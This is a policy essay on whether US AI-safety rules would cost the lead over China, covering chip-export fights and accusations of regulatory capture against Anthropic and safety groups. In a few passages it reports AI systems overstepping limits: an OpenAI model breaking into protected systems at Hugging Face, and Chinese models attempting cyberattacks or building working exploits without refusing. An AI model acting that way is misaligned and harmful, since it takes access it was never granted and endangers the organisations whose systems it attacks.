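Chinese developers are unlikely to speed up suddenly during an American pause. People who expect them to often point to China's large supply of electricity and engineers, but Qian, a scholar of Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that either would matter much over such a short time. Electricity is of limited use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were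 still at American institutions in 2025. This evidence does not show that Chinese developers would slow down.

The formula leaves out some effects that could be large. American companies would still have their chips after a halt and could try ideas their researchers had worked out on paper, so they might make up the lost time quickly. But if AI soon does enough AI research for the leader to keep pulling ahead, a halt is riskier than the table suggests.

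The Sanders-Casar pause would last at least a year if its new regulator took as long to open as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did. In a twelve-month pause, the United States would lose an eight-month lead unless Chinese progress slowed to less than two-thirds of its normal speed. It would lose a four-month lead unless Chinese progress slowed to less than a third of that speed.

### China's own rules and the September dialogue

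China already regulates AI more strictly than the US government does in some respects. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and then register any service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

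Chinese companies caught up considerably while following these rules, so a government check before release does not by itself make a country fall behind. But the rules exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they mostly delay releases. China's experience therefore supports the distinction between delaying a product and delaying research, but it doesn't show that China could stop development for six months and lose nothing.

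The rules also differ in purpose from the American bills. Officials test mainly for content that the government considers politically or socially harmful. The rules have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing models that help with dangerous work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop working attacks on software and answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. Chinese regulators published guidance in September 2025 that lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

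As alarm about AI spread in the United States, Chinese officials were also warning about its threats to security and governance, the Korea Times reported on September 16. Their warnings are some evidence of a shared interest, but they are not an offer to slow down. A government worried about political control might respond by restricting what chatbots can say while it continues to build stronger models.

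The two governments agreed to keep talking after Xi met Trump in Washington. On September 25, the US side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. The Chinese government's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The two names may reflect different subjects, since Beijing could use a general AI dialogue to discuss trade and technology as much as catastrophic risk.

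American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government committed to slowing AI research. Such a commitment would be much harder to check than a promise about weapons launches, because a company can train a model in an ordinary-looking data center.

If a model from one country attacked computers in the other, an incident channel could still help keep an accident from looking like a deliberate attack. But the competitiveness argument depends on whether the Chinese government would accept limits it would not otherwise adopt, and the September announcements contain no such limits.

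### How much slowing Amodei thought the lead would allow

Amodei's "toughest dilemma" was how the United States could slow down if China would not. His September 12 essay gives a partial answer. In a passage quoted by Qian, he wrote that slowing down in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes." If democracies slow by more than that lead, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible so that American companies would have time to be careful.

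This answer accepts, as Johnson did, that losing the lead would be a disaster, but treats the lead as time that can be used for safety. By the 2026 measurements, American companies could fall behind their normal schedule by roughly four to eight months in total without losing the lead, if Chinese developers kept their pace. After using up that time, they could not delay again without first rebuilding the lead. A cautious government would also want to keep part of the lead in reserve, because the measurements are uncertain.

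The United States could easily meet the FRONTIER Act's duties and run a one-month test within the delay that Amodei thinks its lead over China allows. An open-ended halt would exceed that delay, and he would presumably support one only if China joined. His argument also gives Americans a reason to widen the lead by other means, such as stricter controls on chip exports.

Qian thinks this approach could postpone regulation forever, because people who cannot say how large a lead would be enough can always call the present one too small. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, none had a clear answer. People kept saying that China was about to catch up, even though Chinese models had trailed in every general evaluation she considered. Her criticism applies to Johnson as well as to Amodei, though Amodei's rule at least allows companies to slow down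 a little at any lead above zero.

### What an accident would do to the lead

People who argue that regulation would make the United States less competitive consider the burden of rules but usually leave out the harm from an accident that rules might have prevented. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of such harm. Boeing developed the airplane in a hurry to compete with a fuel-efficient model from Airbus, its European rival, and American regulators let the company do much of the certification work itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The airplane stayed out of service for 20 months in the United States and almost four years in China. Airbus passed Boeing as the world's largest maker of airliners in 2019.

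An accident can also hurt a whole industry. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but the safety requirements that followed made American reactors slower and more expensive to build. Orders for new reactors had already been falling for several years, so the accident explains only part of the industry's decline.

A major AI accident could have similar effects. Foreign governments might ban the model or turn to suppliers from other countries, and companies might stop giving agents access to their systems. Congress might then pass the kind of emergency moratorium Johnson wanted to avoid, with even less time to draft it. A modest law passed early would protect the lead if it made such a reaction less likely.

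Suppose an accident would lead to a six-month halt. If a 30-day test set American companies back by a full month, it would have to reduce the chance of that accident by about 17 percentage points to avoid a net loss of time in the race with China. That is a large reduction for one test to achieve. A reporting duty that set companies back by the equivalent of two days would have to reduce the chance by only about one point. The case for reporting is therefore strong even for someone who cares only about the lead. The case for a mandatory test depends on how much of the month would really be lost and on how many people an accident could kill.

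The comparison with Boeing has limits. Passengers could switch to Airbus without worrying that its planes were more dangerous, but Chinese models currently have weaker safeguards than American ones. An accident might make people distrust all AI, in which case the United States would not necessarily fall behind. The accident might also begin with a Chinese model or an open model that no American law could have stopped. The bills also do not guarantee fewer accidents. The argument is strong only for rules that would find dangerous behavior or help stop it.

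### What would settle the question

The size of the lead is the easiest part of the question to settle. Several times a year, CAISI could test every major American and Chinese model on the same private questions and publish the gap in months. It would also need access to the strongest models that American companies have not released, because otherwise the tests would show only the gap between released products.

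Companies could help measure the burden of regulation by disclosing when they finished training each model, when they released it and what delayed it. A year of these records from before and after SB 53 would show whether the law had delayed releases. Companies should also report compliance spending separately from spending on safety work they would do anyway. Congress could phase in testing requirements one risk at a time and collect these figures before adding the next.

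Chinese developers' dependence on American models is harder to measure. The fall of 2026 is a partial test, because American companies had made distillation harder. If Chinese progress slowed as a result, a short American halt would reduce the American lead by less than the simplest calculation suggests. But Chinese companies were also losing access to chips, so researchers would have to separate the two effects, perhaps by comparing companies that had enough chips with those that did not.

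The US government could learn more about China's intentions by making a specific offer in the dialogue, such as equal limits on the largest training runs, with inspections in both countries. If China refused, that would strengthen the case against the United States halting alone, but it would do much less to strengthen the case against requiring incident reports, which are a small burden whatever China does.

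## Chip exports as a test of the China argument

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its most powerful chips to China, nine months before he dismissed the alarm about AI as a hoax. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run frontier AI. Critics argue that if the American lead is too valuable to risk by imposing safety rules, the government should not license the sale of the equipment that Chinese developers most need.

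### Why chips matter to the race

Developers train a frontier model by running tens of thousands of chips together for weeks or months. A company with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models, wait longer for each one, or test fewer ideas. Developers also need chips to run the model for customers after its release. Chinese manufacturers can't yet make comparable chips in large numbers, partly because the United States and its allies restrict exports of the machines used to make them.

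Many in Congress regard chips as the main source of the American lead in AI. Sen. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said the country was ahead "due in large part to our dominance of global compute power" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told senators in June 2026 that export controls were important to preserving that lead (Feith, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026).

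Selling chips to China can shrink the American lead, just as a safety rule can. If extra chips made Chinese developers progress 10 percent faster, they would gain a month on their American rivals every ten months. A 30-day test of American models would shrink the lead by about a month in the worst case.

### From the H200 decision to the November rule

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the government would collect 25 percent. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remained banned. TradingPedia's *Washington Clears Nvidia H200 AI Chip Exports to China* (2025) cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the best chip China could legally buy before. Blackwell was about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training and five times as fast at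 running finished models. On those figures, the best chip a Chinese developer could legally buy for training went from roughly a ninth of a Blackwell's power to two-thirds.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The bureau would now review each application for such licenses on its merits instead of presuming that it would deny them. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

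Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19 show that, as of May 11, the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon says both companies have ties to the Chinese military. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, Tencent's chips could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 19 days.

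But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few," Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia announced in the week of November 16 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite its licenses, and described the earlier shipments as limited and legal. Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, later said that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips. If she was referring to these approvals, she greatly overstated what China had received.

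Chinese companies could also rent time on American chips in other countries instead of buying them. Commerce moved to restrict this on November 16 with an interim rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of data centers' checks on their customers, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent through an intermediary.

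### The case for selling

The administration and Nvidia argue that chip sales to China help the United States win. They say Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, and their money will help it catch up. If they buy from Nvidia, their engineers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching expensive, and the United States will keep a supply it can cut off later. Chinese customers also help pay for Nvidia's research on its next chips, which American companies get first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in written testimony in December 2026 that America wins when the world's AI runs on American chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Watch Live* (2026).

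Huang had also told reporters a year earlier that export restrictions had not slowed China. Administration officials presented the H200 decision as a compromise between selling China everything and leaving the market to Huawei. The Commerce Department stressed that its January rule included extra security conditions.

The dependence argument requires China's cooperation, and there was little sign of it. By the time Trump approved the sales, Beijing had already told Chinese companies to avoid American technology. A government determined to build its own chips can let its developers train on American ones in the meantime. Huang said that Nvidia couldn't offer China weakened chips because "they won't accept that" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). If he is right, keeping China dependent means selling it better chips every few years,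 which prevents the US lead in hardware from growing very large.

The point about research money is weaker. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and made a profit of about $73 billion. It could have paid for all of that research without its Chinese customers.

Huang's claim that restrictions don't work is harder to judge. Chinese models improved quickly under the restrictions but still trailed American ones by several months, and nobody knows how close they would have come with unlimited chips. The H200 sales don't resolve the question either, because too few chips arrived to strengthen Chinese developers or keep them buying from Nvidia.

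### How the Nvidia scandal changed the politics

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power, was a large Nvidia customer. US investigators were looking into whether it had helped get restricted chips into China.

The scandal damaged the export policy. Nvidia had been the most effective opponent of tighter limits, and lawmakers now had reason to doubt its assurances about where its chips went. They also doubted the government's enforcement. Lau and colleagues write, citing the Times, that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, the day of Huang's return.

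Johnson told reporters on the day Huang resigned, "I'm in favor of limiting those exports." He said a consensus was developing in Congress and that recent events "might change a few minds around here" (Morgan, 2026, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*). In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already voted 42 to 2 for a chip-export bill that the White House opposed, Roll Call reported at the time.

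Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors on December 1 and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He said he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. In November 2025, he had said Nvidia had found no diversion. Nvidia's general counsel had already put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, in June 2025 by Huang's account. Huang testified that he learned of this only "sometime later," according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

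Huang also said the United States should always get the most advanced chips first. Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed a law to require this in 2025, the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had lobbied against it, and Huang said he didn't know the bill's details.

Republicans and Democrats used much the same language at the hearing. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, said, "Losing this race is not an option," and wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said people could support chip limits whatever they thought about regulating AI in general. But she also told AP that Huang's conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws for technology companies.

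### Export limits in the defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. Republican leaders tried this in 2025 with preemption of state AI laws. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act tried it the same year, but Nvidia and the White House got the measure removed.

In 2026 the Senate's version of the defense bill contained three export measures. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) describes an early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have given two congressional committees 30 days to review a chip license and possibly block it. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, attacked the bill in January by sharing a post that blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staffers. Rep. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican sponsoring the bill, replied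 that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China but added, "I advise the opposite," according to ArcaMax.

Later versions went further and would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent, but *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times that covers the negotiations up to December 3, gives its length as at least 18 months. Trump had repeatedly said he wanted to keep Blackwells from China, so the ban would mostly stop him from changing his mind, for instance during trade talks with Xi.

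The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad, or monitoring of inventories, to keep buyers from secretly passing the chips on. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own software, which can track where its chips are. The third measure, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

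Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, and so did Jeffries, who expected to replace him as Speaker in January. Jeffries said he "strongly" supported the Senate's provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House was less committed. It had contributed technical comments and language on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bills, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, "The proper chip restrictions are in place."

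Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. He was the last committee leader whose approval the negotiators needed. The measures were not yet law. Thune took a first procedural step that day on a package that would fund the government past December 11 and might also include the defense bill. Negotiators still had to publish a text, and some Democrats wanted to use the bill to cut off money for the war with Iran (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The House had passed its own version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212.

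### What follows for safety rules

Johnson cited China in September as a reason not to legislate and in November as a reason to legislate. The two positions are consistent because limits on chip exports are meant to slow Chinese developers, while a moratorium on AI development would slow American ones. A person who wants to preserve the American lead can support the limits and oppose a moratorium.

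Trump and Sacks have a harder position to defend. In January, Sacks opposed a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales to Chinese companies, and in August he predicted that China would win if American models had to wait for government tests. These views are consistent only if selling the chips weakens China's own chip industry more than it helps China's AI developers, and there is little evidence that it does.

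The chip debate also weakens some other arguments for waiting. Commerce put its November rule into force before the public could comment on it, so the administration accepted that some dangers justify acting first and correcting mistakes later. Congress was ready to require tracking technology that the industry had called unproven, and neither Congress nor Commerce waited for the companies to agree on the rules.

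The H200 licenses give Sacks some support, however. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year, the kind of delay he had warned about. The export bills also don't show that Congress can legislate in an emergency. Mast introduced his in December 2025, and a year later it has advanced only with the help of a scandal and a defense bill.

Concern about China therefore favors laws that burden American developers little or deny something to Chinese ones, rather than inaction in itself. Some safety rules meet both conditions. A requirement to protect model weights from theft, for example, would make it harder for criminals to obtain a dangerous model and for a Chinese company to copy it.

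## Are the safety warnings made in bad faith?

Besides citing competition with China, many opponents of new AI laws said that the people warning about AI stood to gain from the alarm. They made several different accusations, and proving one often does not prove another. For example, a company can lobby for rules that help its business and still believe that its products are dangerous.

| Accusation | Who made it | What would support it |
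|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win rules that hurt its rivals | David Sacks, October 2025 | Proposed rules that burden small competitors more than Anthropic |
| A "Doomer Industrial Complex" of funded groups manufactures the alarm | Sacks | Donors telling groups what to say, or groups saying things they don't believe |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, is not independent | Sacks, September 13, 2026 | METR reports that go easy on Anthropic or overstate danger |
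| The September warnings were an "election-season psyop" | Sacks and his podcast co-hosts, September 2026 | A plan to time the warnings for the midterms |
| Fear of AI is a "hoax," and efforts to limit AI are part of a "SICK conspiracy" | Donald Trump, September 14, 2026 | Evidence that the people giving the warnings know them to be false |

Sacks, who made most of these charges, was no longer Trump's AI adviser in September but still chaired the President's council of science and technology advisers, according to Townhall (2026). In May 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, he called mass job loss and AI that escapes human control "legitimate things to worry about," but said Anthropic was hyping them to pursue an agenda. By that October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the firms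 it is meant to restrain, often by keeping out competitors.

### Why suspicion is reasonable

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this kind of suspicion in 1971. He thought that industries usually obtain their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. A favorable rule is worth a lot to each of a few companies but costs each member of the public very little. If a rule raises a price by $1 for 100 million customers, ten companies can gain $10 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists, and most of the customers won't notice. Often the most valuable favor is a barrier to new competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, did not approve a new major carrier in 40 years.

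In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists wanted the state to ban Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers profited from it. The Baptists were sincere, and they did not need to know the bootleggers. In the AI debate, a safety group could be the Baptist and a leading AI company the bootlegger, though Anthropic could be both.

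Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. A Democrat made a similar claim, that no industry ever asks for regulation. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) responds that 19th-century railroads used federal rules to guarantee their profits. Trump's question also undermines Sacks's theory, because Anthropic can't be seeking the rules for profit if they would bankrupt it.

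Anthropic and AI safety groups do share financial backers. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs his giving, recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode AI, an advocacy group, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to *Follow the Power*, published by the partisan newsletter Amuse on X. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, has spent heavily on AI safety through his foundation, Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advised Good Ventures. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

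### Who would have to follow the rules

Anthropic has proposed safety duties that would exempt small rivals, which counts against the claim that it wants to use regulation to hurt them. Its June 2026 framework would apply to a developer of very large models only if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI also asked for duties on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and none on startups. The House draft that led to the FRONTIER Act set a $500 million revenue threshold for its binding duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic has long pointed to exemptions like these when accused of seeking regulatory capture.

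These proposals would impose duties only on companies above a threshold based on model size. Townhall predicts that Anthropic would clear that threshold and startups would not, but that would leave the startups exempt. The burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for a company that had just crossed the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $600 million in revenue would lose about 3 percent of it, while one with $50 billion would lose 0.04 percent. That might discourage a company about to join the leaders, but most startups would pay nothing.

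Larger competitors have more reason to worry, especially those that publish their models' weights. Because nobody can recall published weights, a rule that lets officials withdraw dangerous models might discourage companies from publishing any. According to Townhall, Meta would suffer most. But OpenAI's policy essay opposes letting safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name."

Sacks also accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." Amodei did want AI companies in democracies to agree to limit the pace of progress, and he wanted the government's help because such an agreement could otherwise be illegal. Each company could then save money on training without losing customers to a faster rival. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing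 commercial advantage." Protecting their commercial position is a good reason for companies to cooperate on safety, and cartels offer their members the same benefit.

Whether a pacing rule protects the leaders depends on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 90. If every company may improve by at most 10 points a year, the rival never catches up. If the rule only makes models above 100 wait for a safety review, the rival can draw level in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. That would probably slow the leaders first, because their models are the most capable of such research.

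The proposals in his second essay would also bind Anthropic in other ways. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei said there that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is some evidence of sincerity, though a company that investors had just valued at about $1.5 trillion could absorb a six-week delay.

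The capture charge also concerns lawsuits. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability." Replacing liability with audits would greatly benefit large companies, because an audit costs about the same however much harm a company's products do, while the damages it might owe in court grow with the harm. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said that the company's draft bill leaves state liability law in place. Even so, a company that passed an audit could cite it in court as evidence that it had been careful.

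### Anthropic's private draft

A company seeking favors would probably ask for more in private than it admits in public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei publicly called for mandatory testing of advanced models in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and compared this to the safety inspections that aircraft must pass. Anthropic also wrote that without a strong federal law, states should keep "full authority to legislate."

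Four months later, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state AI laws, including California's.

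Some of the harshest criticism came from people who want stricter rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety and feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because of its emergency powers and the little room it gave officials to write detailed rules.

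*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published on thezvi, gives Cimino's reply at length. He said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He added that some members would not support any bill that failed to limit state regulation, so Anthropic had to address their concerns. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz answered that nobody circulates a bill they would be unwilling to accept.

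After Amodei's second essay, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists were doing, and contrasted his "high-minded words" with their "mercenary deeds." The contrast fairly describes June and October. But lenient enforcement would help Google and xAI as much as Anthropic, so the draft is poor evidence for Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules to hurt its rivals. The draft looks more like an ordinary company's attempt to make its own regulation bearable, which Stigler would also have expected.

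Anthropic had another reason to want limits on the government's power, because in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers under a President who disliked a particular AI company. The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsors don't work for Anthropic, would also restrict the executive branch to a single procedure for such orders.

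Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that under the bill, the government could act only against an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures, so the threshold is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Mother Jones also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The spending shows how much the company cares about the outcome, but not which outcome it wants.

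### OpenAI and the "policy window"

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published his case for mandatory national rules on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on Congress to pass a law before it adjourns, and its last section is headed "Use the window." To critics, this looked like an admission of bad faith. The newsletter Malone News connects the phrase to the political scientist John Kingdon, who described how people prepare proposals and then wait for a crisis that makes them possible.

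The essay shows that OpenAI saw public alarm as an opportunity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI created the alarm, much of which concerned the company's own failure at Hugging Face. Lehane also asks for a rule that would have bound his company in July. It would require developers to promptly notify any organization if their models bypassed its security and got into its protected systems. None of the main bills in Congress contained that duty.

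OpenAI's record gives more reason for doubt than the essay's timing does. In March 2025, Lehane discussed policy for the new Trump administration with Axios (2025), which observed that AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to talking about beating China. By July 2026, with industry-friendly legislation stuck in Washington, OpenAI was lobbying state by state, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. The September essay says that a recent jump in capabilities led the company to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. But politics had changed by then too, so it is unclear which change led to the new position. The position is still useful to Congress, because a company that has publicly asked for binding rules will find it harder to oppose them later.

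### How independent METR is

Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should have employee-like access to AI companies. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." The link to investors is easy to confirm, since METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that Open Philanthropy funds METR. Open Philanthropy is not on METR's list, which is incomplete, but it recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the research center that METR later split from.

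METR says it has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. That rule does not cover investors such as Tallinn. METR also uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it discloses. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR needs staff who could otherwise work at frontier companies, because the companies' arguments that their models are safe are getting harder to check. Having evaluators who understand the work therefore means accepting some personal ties.

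METR's reports are better evidence of its independence than its list of donors, because they include criticism that an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would not have published. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report, which cited a staff survey as evidence that AI was not yet dangerously speeding up the company's research. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no."

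But METR might still exaggerate danger at every company, Anthropic included, if its donors and staff already believe that AI is extremely dangerous. METR's criticism of Anthropic doesn't rule that out. The best check is to let evaluators with different backers, including government agencies, repeat METR's tests.

An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a more obvious conflict of interest. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's draft bill would allow such payments as long as they did not depend on the result, but an evaluator paid on those terms can still have a strong reason to want its contract renewed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

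### The network and the September timing

Critics saw signs of coordination in the reaction to Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 p.m. on September 8, 18 minutes before he posted his thread. Within 15 minutes, three people had shared the thread with their own comments. They were at Encode AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Network. The first two groups had grants from Tallinn's fund, but the grant that Amuse on X cites went to the AI Policy Institute, not the AI Policy Network. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after Coxon posted it. According to Malone News, the Journal and TechCrunch both reported that Hubinger and Coxon had timed their statements together.

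Coxon had obviously planned his announcement and told a newspaper first, as people who resign in protest often do. The groups that shared his thread exist to spread such warnings, and the grants help explain why they could share it so fast. The grants don't show that anyone was insincere, since donors normally choose groups that already agree with them. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

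Other signs are weaker. Townhall reports that 76 percent of sampled accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but most X users live outside the United States. Malone News argues that rival chief executives could not have endorsed Amodei's essay the same afternoon without advance notice. They may have had some, but the essay was only 3,800 words long and they had hours to read it. Malone News also cites as suspicious that Bernie Sanders announced his bill five days before Coxon resigned, but Sanders was responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

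Calls for regulation also long predate the campaign season. Dario Amodei discussed AI oversight with a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Not all advocates wanted a mass movement, either. The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that many of the more technocratic ones had hesitated to work with Sanders or the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Many on the left had distrusted AI safety groups because they saw them as part of Silicon Valley.

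Sacks gave CBS News a milder version of his charge on September 14, saying that political actors had an incentive to amplify fears of AI during an election season, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This is much easier to believe than a planned operation, though both parties had political incentives. Democrats could use the alarm against Republicans, and Republicans defending the AI boom had reasons to play it down.

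Coxon's finances are evidence against the idea that he issued his warning to make money. He left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he gave up shares in a company that was preparing to go public. Townhall says he had been there for no more than four months. Someone who wanted to get rich from Anthropic would have stayed quiet and waited. But people also give up money for mistaken beliefs, so his decision doesn't show that he was right. He may still have wanted attention or influence, and his decision isn't evidence of why other people promoted his thread.

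Coxon also had no secret to expose. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." Sacks is right that his warning was therefore a forecast, but the answer makes Coxon more credible, since someone trying to cause a panic would have been tempted to say yes.

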